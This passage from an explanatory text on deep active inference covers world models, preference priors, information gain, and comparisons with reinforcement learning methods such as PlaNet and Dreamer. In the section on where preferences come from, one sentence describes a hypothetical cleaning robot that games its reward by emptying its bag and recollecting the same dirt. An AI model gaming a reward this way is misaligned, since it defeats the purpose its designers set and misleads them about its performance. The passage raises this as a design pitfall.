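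Ueltzhöffer wrote the goal into the prior. The first latent unit always holds one tenth of the position reading, with a standard deviation of 0.01. After step 20, a fixed prior replaces the transition model's prior for this unit. Its mean is 0.1, which corresponds to position 1.0, and its standard deviation is also 0.01. If the car is still at the bottom of the valley, the unit's value is −0.05, so the divergence for that unit alone is 0.15² / (2 × 0.01²) = 112.5 nats per step. The agent can avoid this only by being at the goal in time. Training adjusts the policy network together with the other networks so that the free energy of the observations the agent actually receives is low, and the agent does not imagine or score plans.

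This creates a problem for backpropagation. In an ordinary variational autoencoder the observations are fixed data, but here they depend on the weights, because the policy network moves the car. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight w in the policy network contains the product

(∂F/∂o) × (∂o/∂a) × (∂a/∂w)

The first and last factors come from the agent's own networks. The middle factor, the effect of an action on what the agent observes next, depends on the shape of the hill, the friction and the motor. The agent doesn't have the equations for these, and in many environments this derivative doesn't exist.

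Ueltzhöffer therefore used evolution strategies, a method that needs only the value of F. It replaces the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each update draws 10,000 sets of weights, θᵢ = μ + σεᵢ, and simulates one run of 30 steps with each. The estimated gradient for μ is the average of F(θᵢ) εᵢ / σ, so the mean moves towards the weights that gave a low free energy. A similar step adjusts σ. This is the score-function estimator, applied to weights instead of latent states. Averaging over 10,000 runs makes its high variance manageable, but training took 30,000 updates, or 300 million simulated runs, which is more than any real robot could perform. The simulation took less than three and a half hours on one graphics card because the simulated car is simple.

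At first the agent drove straight at the slope and got stuck. After about 250 updates, it learned that moving left first took it higher, and the free energy dropped sharply. By the end of training, it moved a short way left, climbed directly to position 1.0 and stayed there, using just enough force to counteract the slope. Samples from its generative model, generated without interacting with the environment, closely matched the real trajectories.

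However, Ueltzhöffer's transition model takes only the previous latent state as input, not the action. It learned how the world unfolds when the agent behaves as usual, but not what each action causes. In a test that points to this difference, Ueltzhöffer imposed the usual series of motor settings on the model, delayed by ten steps, and sampled the positions that should go with them. Nine of ten samples showed the usual trajectory, also delayed by ten steps. But for the first ten steps, the model predicted that the car would stay where it was despite a strong push to the left. Ueltzhöffer attributes this partly to the agent following its best trajectory so closely that it sees little else.

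Later agents avoid the unknown derivative by separating the learning of the model from the choice of actions. When the model learns from a record of past observations and actions, both are fixed data, so ordinary backpropagation works. To choose an action, the agent uses the learned transition model in place of the physics. This model is a neural network, so its derivatives are available if needed. The agent in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026), for example, improves its plans by gradient descent through the learned model. Other agents only compare the predicted results of several plans, which requires no derivatives.

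### Learning from recorded actions

Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, took this approach with the three networks described above. Their transition model and encoder both receive the action, and no latent unit has a meaning fixed in advance. The loss for each step is the corresponding term of the sequence free energy, estimated from a single sample. They tried it on a mountain car with a noisy position sensor. Later that year, Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference*, extended the work to images:

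| Task | Observation | Latent units | Transition model | Training data | Steps per training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Noisy position | 4 | Two hidden layers of 20 units | Random driving | 100 |
| Car racing (simulated) | Colour image, 96 × 96 pixels | 16 | One network with 128 hidden units | Seven human drives | 15 |
| Robot in a warehouse | Camera image | 128 | Recurrent network with 400 units | Drives up and down the aisles | 10 |

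On the mountain car, the random driver had a 10% chance of picking a new direction at each step and otherwise repeated its last action. This persistence matters because a driver that picked a new direction at every step would rarely build up speed. To plan, the agent simulated eight 90-step sequences of pushes and compared their expected free energy.

The imagined trajectories suggest that the model had learned to represent the car's velocity and its own uncertainty about that velocity. When the car started with a random velocity, a single position reading was not enough to predict where it would go, and the trajectories spread out. When the car always started at rest, the entropy of the predictions was about ten times lower.

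Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues compared their agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning method that learns the value of each action from rewards. On the mountain car, agents with models trained on 100 or 1,000 random episodes had consistently high success rates, well above the DQN's. On the racing track, the agent scored highly after a few human drives, while the DQN needed many episodes to earn any reward.

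But the comparison gives the active inference agents an advantage. Someone drove the car up the mountain by hand to show them the goal, and the racing model learned from people who already drove well. The DQN had to find its rewards by trial and error. The comparison is good evidence that a model can learn from little data when the data are good, but weaker evidence that active inference learns faster than reinforcement learning.

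In the warehouse, the robot turned from a random starting position towards the middle of the aisle, drove along it and turned round at the end. It recovered when pushed. The researchers show this in a single trial and give no success rate. They acknowledge that the model could not tell one aisle from another. It had trained on ten-step sequences, each covering one second of driving, and could not predict far ahead or keep a map. The racing model likewise learned that the road continues but did not learn the track's layout.

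### Memory and chance in the same state

Memories are this short partly because the model samples its latent state afresh at every step, and the sampling noise gradually corrupts stored information. Suppose one latent unit records which aisle the robot is in, and each transition adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 steps without new evidence of the aisle, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7. In principle the transition model could learn to add no noise to that unit, but Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* that training may never find this solution.

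They designed the recurrent state-space model, which splits the state into a deterministic part h and a random part s:

- Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Imagined state: p(sₜ|hₜ)
- Filtered state: q(sₜ|hₜ, oₜ)
- Prediction of the observation: p(oₜ|hₜ, sₜ)

The function f is a recurrent neural network, which receives its own previous output as part of its input. In Hafner and colleagues' agent, PlaNet, it had 200 units, and the random part was a 30-dimensional Gaussian. The memory can carry information over many steps without adding noise, while the random part allows several possible futures from the same memory. The observation can influence the memory only through the sampled state s, because a direct connection would let the network copy the image to the decoder without learning a useful latent state.

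PlaNet's training loss is the sequence free energy plus a term for predicting rewards. It is not an active inference agent, because it chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward, with no term for information gain. Hafner and colleagues tested it on six simulated control tasks with camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. In one task, a cart can roll out of the camera's view, so the agent has to remember where the cart is. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet came close on most tasks to D4PG, a strong method without a learned model that had trained for 100,000 episodes. PlaNet scored 662 to D4PG's 524 on a running task, but 700 to D4PG's 985 on a task where a finger has to spin an object.

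Hafner and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two parts. Both parts mattered on all six tasks, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all. They suggest that the random part may help because the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full starting state, or because noise in the predictions makes the planner choose more robust actions.

The design spread quickly, mostly through Dreamer, a series of reinforcement learning agents built on it. Oh reports that a single configuration of Dreamer handles on the order of hundreds of tasks. Oh also explains the design's advantage over an earlier world model by Ha and Schmidhuber, which used its recurrent memory only for prediction and gave its encoder only the current image. In a recurrent state-space model, the encoder also receives the memory, so the agent can use what came before to interpret an ambiguous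 image.

The warehouse robot already used a recurrent transition model, for which Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues cite Hafner's findings. Fujii and Murata go further and stack two recurrent state-space models. The slow one is meant to track the overall progress of a task, such as where the balls are and whether the lid is on the pot, and the fast one is meant to track shorter-lived details. When a single level replaced the two, their robot's success rate fell from 70.7% to 51.2%. The random parts of the states are categorical, which rules out the reparameterisation trick. Oh notes that Dreamer handles such states with a "straight-through" gradient, in which backpropagation treats the sampled category as if it were the vector of probabilities.

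The deterministic part has no spread, so an active inference agent can't expect to learn anything about it. In Fujii and Murata's version of the expected free energy, the information gain covers only the random part of the fast state.

The standard loss also trains the transition model to predict only one step ahead, from one filtered state to the next, but planning requires predicting many steps in a row without observations. Hafner and colleagues devised an additional loss, called latent overshooting, for longer predictions. It helped several other model designs, but their final agent did not need it. Errors can still accumulate over a long imagined sequence.

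### The agent's behaviour decides what it can learn

A transition model can learn the effect of an action in a given situation only if its data contain that combination or something similar. Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues assumed that their training data covered the observations and actions the agent would encounter, and they expected this assumption to fail in more complex environments. When they trained the mountain car model on a single random episode, the agent could solve the task only if the car had happened to reach the top in that episode.

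Human demonstrations also have gaps. Fujii and Murata operated their robot by remote control and recorded five demonstrations of every sensible pair of movements. None showed the robot taking a ball out of an empty pot, since that would achieve nothing. When the model predicted the result of this action in a scene with one blue ball, it produced an image with red balls on both the dish and the pan. Such mistakes were the main cause of the robot's failures. The robot would close its gripper on nothing because the model had predicted that the ball would end up in the right place.

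The agent can also collect its own data while it learns. PlaNet starts with five episodes of random actions and then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode, in which it acts on its current plans with some added noise. This worked better than collecting all the data at random on all six tasks, and was necessary on three. Random actions hardly ever make a simulated robot walk, for example, so a model trained on them learns little about walking.

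The agent uses the model to choose its actions, but the model learns only from the results of those actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a region is useless, the agent stays away and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

Nuijten and de Vries measured how narrow the resulting experience can be. Their agent starts with no data and retrains its networks every 100 steps on everything it has seen. They ran it with and without the information terms of the expected free energy, on tasks where the preferred observations are far from the start. Without those terms, the agent rated all the trajectories it could imagine as equally good, so it had no reason to explore. After ten episodes of swinging up a pendulum, it had visited 26% of a grid of possible states, compared with 58% for the full agent. With an acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum, the figures were 0.2% and 17%.

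To seek out unfamiliar states, the agent has to recognise them, which requires a distribution over the transition model's weights. Nuijten and de Vries use one for the last layer only. If φ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute from the state and action, the variance of the predicted next state is

(1 + φᵀSφ) Σ

where Σ is the ordinary noise of the transition and the matrix S summarises the training data. The term φᵀSφ is small for features like those in the data and large for unfamiliar ones. After one episode with the pendulum, the median information gain about the transition weights was 0.038 nats in states the agent had visited and 0.105 in states it had not. This measure covers only the last layer, however, and treats the features themselves as certain. It also lags behind events, since a surprising observation can take up to 100 steps to affect the model.

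More data don't help if the transition model cannot represent what happens. Nuijten and de Vries also tried balancing a pole on a cart between two walls, and their agent failed with all six random seeds, as did the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. Their transition model predicts smooth changes with the same amount of noise everywhere, but a cart that hits a wall stops abruptly. Collisions made up 18% of the data but 62% of the error in the cart's predicted velocity.

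## How are goals built in, and how does this differ from a reward?

A transition model only predicts what actions lead to. An agent's preferences among those outcomes come from the preference prior, p̃(o). The designer of a deep agent cannot write this prior out as a table, so they have to define it indirectly.

### Where the preferences come from

Many deep agents take a reward function r from a reinforcement learning task and turn it into a probability:

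p̃(o) ∝ exp(r(o))

Then ln p̃(o) is the reward minus a constant, and the preference term of the expected free energy, −E[ln p̃(o)], is the negative expected reward. Each extra unit of reward adds one nat to ln p̃(o), so an observation with reward 3 is e (about 2.7) times as probable under p̃ as one with reward 2. Nuijten and de Vries give their agent the function r directly, but the agent still has to find out where in its latent space the rewarding observations occur and which actions lead there.

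Turning a reward into a probability only works if someone has already written a good reward function. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that such functions are not naturally available, and that the approach works well only in well-engineered environments. A cleaning robot rewarded for every gram of dirt it collects could score well by emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the same dirt again, and expressing the reward as a probability does nothing to prevent this.

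A designer who can't write a formula for success may still have an example of it, such as a temperature of 37°C or a photograph of a tidy table. The preference prior can then be a Gaussian centred on that target, with a width the designer must choose. Narrowing the standard deviation from 1°C to 0.1°C increases the penalty for a reading of 35°C, relative to the target, from 2 nats to 200. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that few artificial agents have used target observations, because high-dimensional ones are hard to match. Two photographs of the same tidy table can differ in nearly every pixel if the light has changed.

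Stating the goal as a region of latent space, rather than in pixels, is unreliable because training decides what the latent coordinates mean. Take the one-weight decoder from earlier, which predicts an observation of ws for a latent state s. Training can end with w = 1 or w = −1, and both models have the same free energy if the encoder flips its sign to match. Yet a preference for s near 1 makes the agent seek positive observations under one model and negative observations under the other. The meaning of the coordinates can also drift while the agent keeps learning, so a goal that was once right may later correspond to different observations. For this reason, Nuijten and de Vries never place preferences on the latent state. The information gain does not have this problem, because any invertible relabelling of the latent states leaves it unchanged.

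Ueltzhöffer's mountain car agent avoided the difficulty by tying one latent unit to the position reading. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to pass a preferred observation through the encoder and use the resulting latent state as the goal. The program has to repeat this whenever the encoder changes. The goal can contain only what the encoder has learned to represent, so if the latent state leaves out the colour of a ball, the agent can't aim for a red one.

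The last option is to learn the preferences. The car racing and mountain car agents of Çatal and colleagues learned theirs from demonstrations by people who drove the car. With demonstrations, the designer doesn't need to write a formula for the goal, but the data don't separate the goal from the route to it. If a driver spends 80 of 100 steps reaching the summit, a distribution fitted to all 100 steps puts most of its probability on the slopes. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses a related problem by looking for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Mazzaglia and colleagues also mention agents that learn preferences from their own past, essentially by counting what they encounter, so that they come to prefer whatever they have met most often. This is sensible for an animal in a good habitat, but less so for a robot that has always been stuck in a corner.

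### Hard goals, soft goals and intermediate goals

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) reports that researchers have paid little attention to what difference the choice of preference distribution makes, and compares preferences along two dimensions. The first is whether they are hard or soft. A hard preference puts almost all the probability on one state, while a soft one spreads it over several states according to their distance from the goal. The second is whether the agent uses goal shaping, which gives it a separate preference distribution for each future time step, and together these mark out a path. Without goal shaping, the same distribution applies at every step.

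The world was a three-by-three grid of tiles. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn what their actions did. They started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. Six of the 256 possible plans succeeded. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

With hard goals and shaping, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft goals and shaping took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, the success rate fell sharply at around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. Soft goals did slightly better than hard ones without shaping, as agents spent 15% of the time at the goal compared with 14.2%, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion. The agents without shaping found all six routes, whereas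 those with shaping settled on one and learned less about the rest of the grid.

Without shaping, the agent fails because it can prefer an unfamiliar plan to one that works. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A familiar plan that solves the task puts the agent on a wrong tile three times before it arrives. Each of those three steps has a risk of −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats, and the plan's total is 13.9 nats. If a plan is so unfamiliar that the agent considers all nine tiles equally likely at every step, each step has a risk of only 1.91 nats, because a flat distribution is closer to the preference than a peak on the wrong tile is. The total over four steps is 7.6 nats, so the agent prefers the unfamiliar plan. With shaping, each step has its own preference, which the working plan matches, and that plan's total falls to 0.3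 nats.

Torresan and colleagues interpret this as an implicit drive to explore, separate from the information terms. It also means that a low risk is not a reliable sign that the agent knows how to reach its goal. Their agents often succeeded anyway, because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next. The experiment used tables and a tiny environment, so it does not show how large these effects are with neural networks.

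### The exploration weight is in the preference

The expected free energy has no separate weight for exploration, and its supporters often count this as an advantage over methods that add a bonus to the reward. But suppose the designer multiplies the reward by a constant λ before turning it into a probability. Up to a constant, the score of a plan becomes

G(π) = −λ E[r(o)] − information gain

Dividing by λ does not change the ranking of the plans, so the quantity to maximise becomes the expected reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) derives the same weighting.

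Say the agent beside the cheese box can sniff at it, which yields 0.275 nats of information and no reward, or eat a crumb with a reward of 0.5, which yields no information. With the usual softmax rule, its choice depends on λ like this:

| λ | G of sniffing | G of eating the crumb | Probability of sniffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.275 | −0.05 | 56% |
| 1 | −0.275 | −0.5 | 44% |
| 10 | −0.275 | −5 | 0.9% |

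The ranking of the plans reverses at λ = 0.55. An agent that always took the plan with the highest expected reward would eat the crumb whatever the value of λ, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which plan has the highest expected reward. For an active inference agent, λ determines how much reward it will give up for a nat of information. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that as λ goes to infinity, the plan with the lowest expected free energy always maximises reward, and the remaining terms only break ties.

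The scale of the reward also affects which plan best meets the goal. If the agent can observe the state exactly, G is just the divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions. With a preference of 0.8 for finding cheese, a plan that finds it 80% of the time has a G of zero, while a plan that finds it every time has a G of 0.223 nats. Because the agent minimizes G, it prefers the plan that misses the cheese one time in five. A designer who writes 0.8 to mean "fairly important" may therefore get an agent that deliberately chooses the less reliable plan. Multiplying the underlying reward by ten raises the preference for cheese to 0.999999, which makes the unreliable plan worse by 2.27 nats.

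Nuijten and de Vries acknowledge that the scale of the preference acts as an exploration weight, but defend it on practical grounds. One scale worked for all four of their control problems, and on the three where they varied it, the agent succeeded with every random seed down to a tenth of that scale. When they added an exploration bonus to PETS, a reinforcement learning method that plans with an ensemble of networks, the best weight for the bonus changed from problem to problem. The exploration weight may well be easier to set as a preference scale, though four small simulated problems are limited evidence.

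### What Dreamer shares and what it lacks

Active inference is most fairly compared with model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns a model of the world before deciding how to act. Dreamer, the series of agents built on the recurrent state-space model, learns its world model in much the same way as the agents described so far, so one could hardly tell the two kinds of agent apart from their world models alone. Dreamer trains a policy network and a value function on trajectories simulated with its world model. The value function is a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. Some active inference agents also train a policy network, which makes them similar to policy gradient methods.

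Dreamer treats the reward as a signal from the environment and learns to predict it along with the images. In active inference, the reward is part of the agent's own model and describes what the agent expects to observe. Mazzaglia and colleagues conclude that each reinforcement learning environment has to supply its own reward, while an active inference agent would pursue its preferences in any environment. This distinction is clear in theory, but it becomes less clear when a programmer copies the environment's reward function into p̃, as many do.

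The information gain is a more substantial difference. Nuijten and de Vries observe that in methods such as Dreamer, the model's uncertainty mainly keeps the planner from exploiting the model's errors. The agent doesn't seek out situations where its model is uncertain, and explores through randomness in its plans or its policy. An agent that minimises the full expected free energy will give up some reward to visit such situations. The information it expects to gain depends on what it already believes, so the value of visiting the same place can change as its beliefs change. A value function that depends only on the state of the world cannot represent this.

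However, seeking information does not separate active inference from reinforcement learning. Several reinforcement learning methods reward an agent for gaining information about its model. Nuijten and de Vries note in their survey that some deep active inference agents leave out the information terms, or drop them when a reward is present.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning also has its own way of treating decisions as inference, called control as inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, set it beside active inference in a common notation. It adds a variable to the model, O, which equals 1 if a time step was optimal, and gives it the probability

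p(O = 1|s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

where the rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. The agent then assumes that O = 1 at every step and infers which actions it must have taken.

Done carelessly, this makes the agent too optimistic. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −1, and a gamble gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The probability of O = 1 is e^−1, or 0.37, for the safe action and 0.5 + 0.5 × e^−10, or 0.50, for the gamble. The gamble therefore scores higher, even though its average reward is −5, because assuming success means assuming good luck. The standard remedy is to fix the agent's beliefs about what follows an action to the transition model's predictions, so that only the actions can change. The agent then compares average rewards of −1 and −5. If all actions are equally likely in advance, the objective also includes the entropy of the actions,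 which encourages the agent to vary its choices.

Active inference adds no such variable. According to Millidge, it encodes goals through priors, whereas control as inference encodes them through conditioning. Control as inference therefore keeps its model of the world separate from its goals, while active inference uses a model biased towards the outcomes the agent prefers. As the derivation of the expected free energy showed, the objective contains an information gain term when the goal is in the prior over observations, but not when it is in the likelihood. Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference provides only random exploration, while active inference directs the agent towards informative observations. When they moved the goal in active inference into the likelihood, the objective became the one that control as inference uses in fully observed environments.

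Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, show how closely related the objectives are. They begin with the variational free energy of a model that includes the preferences, and obtain different kinds of planning by adding entropies to it at each future step:

| What the agent minimises | Terms added to the free energy |
|---|---|
| KL control, an early form of control as inference | None |
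| Negative expected reward | + entropy of the action, given the previous state |
| Risk | As for expected reward, − entropy of the next state, given the previous state and action |
| Full expected free energy | As for risk, + 2 × entropy of the observation given the state and the model's parameters, − entropy of the observation given the state alone |

The action entropy term in the second row corrects the optimism of the first. The further terms are specific to active inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls active inference a form of control as inference, and *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with partial observations. Given the table, classifying active inference as control as inference seems reasonable, if the category can include objectives that reward information.

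### Is it reinforcement learning under another name?

A sceptic will say that deep active inference is reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus and a new vocabulary. Wei's analysis makes this objection precise, although Wei did not write it as an attack. If we treat the agent's belief as its state, the expected free energy becomes an ordinary sum of rewards, where the reward at each step is E[ln p̃(o)] plus the information gain.

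In principle, reinforcement learning does not need the bonus. Suppose opening the box gives a reward of 1 if it contains cheese and −1 if it is empty, and walking away gives 0. Opening it at once is worth 0 on average. If the agent sniffs first, it smells cheese with probability 0.55, and opening the box is then worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If it smells nothing, it walks away. Sniffing first is therefore worth 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.35. A Bayes-optimal agent, which takes into account how its own beliefs will change, will sniff for the expected reward alone.

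The standard active inference agent scores fixed sequences of actions, so "sniff, then open" has the same expected reward of zero as opening the box blindly. Adding information gain gives the agent a reason to sniff. Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, this addition tightens the limit on how far the agent can fall short of the Bayes-optimal one. The assumptions are demanding because every step must offer at least two nats of information, and the preferences must be strong enough to keep the agent on its task.

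But information gain and the value of information are different quantities. Doubling the rewards raises the value of sniffing first from 0.35 to 0.70, and nailing the box shut reduces it to zero, but the information gain is 0.275 nats in every case. Wei warns that an agent with weak preferences may be distracted by worthless information like this.

The risk remains in sophisticated inference, a recursive version of active inference in which the agent considers how it would update its beliefs and choose again at each later step. This agent can already see that sniffing leads to a better decision, and it also receives the information gain. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* shows that with infinitely strong preferences, known transitions and exact inference, the recursive version maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The standard version does so only for a single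 step, because it adds up the scores of all plans that begin with the same action, including plans the agent would abandon once it saw what happened.

de Vries gives the best-developed reply. Reinforcement learning can represent uncertainty and explore, de Vries grants, but its designers often add these abilities as separate components, whereas active inference combines them in one variational objective. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) likewise describes information gain as intrinsic to the framework. There is a practical side to this. An agent that measures only how surprised it is knows that it is uncertain, but not about what. It needs explicit beliefs to work out which action would reduce its uncertainty. A screen of random static stays unpredictable for ever, so a bonus for prediction errors would keep an agent watching it. The information gain runs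 out once the agent has learned that the static is random.

The claim that nothing is added by hand is harder to defend. In de Vries's derivation, the agent's model contains two "epistemic priors" besides its predictions and preferences. One favours plans that lead to varied states, and the other favours states with informative observations. Minimising the variational free energy yields the expected free energy only if the model includes these priors in exactly the right form. Unlike ordinary priors, they also depend on the agent's current beliefs. Nuijten and colleagues prove that they amount to adding entropy terms to the objective. The designer therefore still adds exploration to the model, where a reinforcement learning designer would add it to the reward.

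de Vries holds that the exploratory term also follows from first principles in agents made up of smaller agents. Other researchers have derived it from physics, but Wei notes that their derivation assumes that future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that nobody knows whether real environments satisfy this.

de Vries further suggests that a preference model avoids a separate layer of reward design. Torresan and colleagues disagree, arguing that specifying the preferences is in effect designing a reward function, with soft and hard goals in the place of dense and sparse rewards. The agent that de Vries later built with Nuijten supports them, since its preferences are the exponential of a reward function that the researchers supplied.

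The objection is therefore right about most existing deep agents, and those without information terms lack even the bonus. But the theory prescribes a particular bonus, measured in the same units as the preferences, whereas a reinforcement learning designer has to choose one from many. Whether this produces better agents has to be tested empirically, and de Vries concedes that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated".

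## How is a plan scored with neural networks?

The expected free energy averages over every state and observation that a plan could lead to. An agent with tables can add these up, but an agent with networks has to estimate the average from samples. For one plan, the program does the following:

1. It draws a latent state from the encoder's latest belief.
2. It gives this state and the plan's first action to the transition model, which outputs a mean and standard deviation for the next latent state, and draws a value from that distribution.
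3. It passes the drawn state to the decoder, which outputs a distribution over observations. If a term of the score calls for an actual observation, the program draws one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new state and the next action until the plan ends.
5. It repeats the whole rollout many times, averages each term of the score over the rollouts and adds up the time steps.

Averaging over more rollouts gives a more accurate score. If the score varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 1 nat, an average over 100 rollouts is off by about 0.1 nats. An average over four is off by about 0.5 nats, which is more than the 0.275-nat difference between the two plans in the cheese example.

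### Which terms are easy

The preference term, −E[ln p̃(o)], is the simplest. The program evaluates the preference prior at each sampled observation and averages. If the predicted observation is a Gaussian N(m, v) and the preference prior is N(c, w²), no sampling of observations is necessary, because the term equals

½ ln(2πw²) + [(m − c)² + v] / 2w²

Ambiguity is nearly as easy to compute. For each sampled state, the program takes the variance v from the decoder and calculates the Gaussian's entropy, ½ ln(2πev). It then averages the entropies over the sampled states.

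The entropy of the predicted observations, H[q(o|π)], is difficult to compute, and both the risk and the information gain contain it. The distribution q(o|π) mixes the decoder's outputs for all the states the plan might lead to, and the entropy of such a mixture has no closed form. The direct estimate uses nested sampling. For each sampled observation, the program draws a fresh set of states, averages the probability of the observation over them and takes the logarithm. With 100 observations and 100 states for each, this requires 10,000 evaluations per time step and plan. The estimate is also biased, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. A small inner sample therefore makes the entropy and the information gain look too large.

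One way to avoid this is to define the preferences over latent states. Çatal and colleagues scored each plan by adding the ambiguity to the divergence between predicted and preferred states. This divergence has a closed form when both distributions are Gaussian.

Another method is to pass each imagined observation through the encoder and measure how far the resulting belief is from the predicted state. This takes little compute, but it relies on the encoder's uncertainty being right. In the one-number model from earlier, with a predicted state of N(0, 1), an observation should yield 0.347 nats. The encoder there was overconfident, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.707, and its average divergence from the predicted state is 0.568 nats. If the program instead compares the two densities at the latent state that produced the imagined observation, the same encoder gives 0.193 nats.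 An overconfident encoder can thus make an observation look far more or far less informative than it is, depending on which comparison the program uses.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

So far the information gain has concerned the hidden state, such as whether the box holds cheese. An agent can also be unsure what its actions do, which is uncertainty about the weights θ of the transition model. Measuring directly how much an outcome would change its belief about the weights would mean retraining the model on every imagined outcome. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent expression that needs only predictions:

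information gain about θ = H[E p(s′|s, a, θ)] − E[H[p(s′|s, a, θ)]]

Here s′ is the next state, and the averages run over the agent's belief about θ. The expression is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose an agent considers two models of a door equally credible. One gives the door a probability of 0.9 of opening when pushed, and the other gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so pushing the door should yield the difference, 0.368 nats, of information about which model is right. Updating the agent's beliefs gives the same number. When the door opens, the credibility of the first model rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the uncertainty about which model is right falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats.

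If both models give a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction is again 0.5, but each model's own entropy is now also 0.693 nats, so pushing the door gives no information about which model is right.

An ordinary network with a single set of weights would output 0.5 in both cases. Its averaged prediction is its only prediction, so the two entropies are equal and their difference is always zero. Adding a variance output doesn't help, because that variance describes how noisy the outcome is, not whether more data would improve the prediction.

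Dropout is the substitute for a distribution over weights that needs the least training and storage, because it uses only one network. It switches off random units, normally only during training. If it also does so at prediction time, running the same state and action through the network many times gives a spread of predictions. Information gain should run out as data accumulate, but this spread depends heavily on how often units are switched off and may not shrink with more data. For example, if a prediction rests on one unit that is off 10% of the time, with the usual rescaling to keep the average right, the standard deviation is a third of the average prediction whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million.

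The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data, so their predictions can differ where data are lacking. Using an ensemble takes several times as much computation as using one network. It also provides only a few candidate models, so the predicted information gain from five equally credible networks can't exceed ln 5, or 1.609 nats. Networks of the same design may also make the same mistake far from the data, and the agent will then wrongly treat their shared prediction as well established.

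### Two agents that seek information about their models

In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) gave every weight of the transition model its own Gaussian distribution instead of using dropout or an ensemble. They did this to stay close to the theory's variational principles. The training loss is the usual free energy plus the divergence of these distributions from a standard normal prior, and the reparameterisation trick works on weights as it does on latent states. To score a plan, the program draws sets of weights and simulates several trajectories with each.

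Their full score has three terms: the predicted reward, the information gain about states and the information gain about parameters. In the experiments, though, the agent saw the true state of the environment, so the information gain about states dropped out. They also fixed the variance of the transition model. The average entropy is then the same for every plan, and only the entropy of the averaged prediction remains to be estimated. They estimated it from the distances between samples. In one dimension, with n samples and a distance ρᵢ from sample i to its nearest neighbour, the estimate is

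H ≈ (1/n) Σ ln(nρᵢ) + ln 2 + 0.577

A plan scores well if different draws of the weights predict outcomes that lie far apart, because widely spread predictions have high entropy. The experiments used five draws.

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues switched to an ensemble of networks in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020). Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the change in the state, and a separate network predicts the reward. The preference prior is a Gaussian centred on the highest reward available. Both it and the predicted reward have variance 1, so the preference part of the score is half the squared difference between the predicted reward and the highest reward. On a task where the highest reward is 1, each step without reward adds a penalty of 0.5 nats. The agent will accept this penalty if it expects to gain more than 0.5 nats of information about its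 model.

Both agents search for plans with the cross-entropy method. Each agent starts with a broad Gaussian distribution over action sequences, draws many sequences from it and scores them. It then fits a new Gaussian to the best ones and repeats. After the last round, it carries out the first action and plans again.

| | 2019 agent | 2020 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about weights | A Gaussian for each weight | Ensemble |
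| Transition network | Two layers of 500 units | Two layers of 400 units |
| Length of plan | 12 steps | 30 steps |
| Plans drawn per round | 1,000 | 700 |
| Plans kept per round | 100 | 70 |
| Rounds | 10 | 7 |
| Random episodes at the start | 5 | 1 |

The agents therefore score 10,000 and 4,900 plans per decision. A single Gaussian can't reproduce the softmax distribution over plans that the theory prescribes, but Tschantz and colleagues argue that the agent only needs to find the peak.

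The 2019 experiments tested exploration and control separately. On the mountain car, the agent covered more of the possible positions and velocities over 100 rounds than an agent that sought only reward or one that added random noise to its actions. For control, the researchers used an inverted pendulum and a hopping robot with 15 state variables, and compared the agent with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method without a learned world model. The agent performed well within 100 rounds on both tasks, and they estimated that it was an order of magnitude more data-efficient than DDPG. But they had switched off the information gain and used point-estimate weights for these two tasks. The control results are therefore evidence for planning with a learned model, which reinforcement learning researchers were already doing, but not evidence for or against expected free energy.

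The 2020 experiments put the two halves together:

| Task | Reward | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
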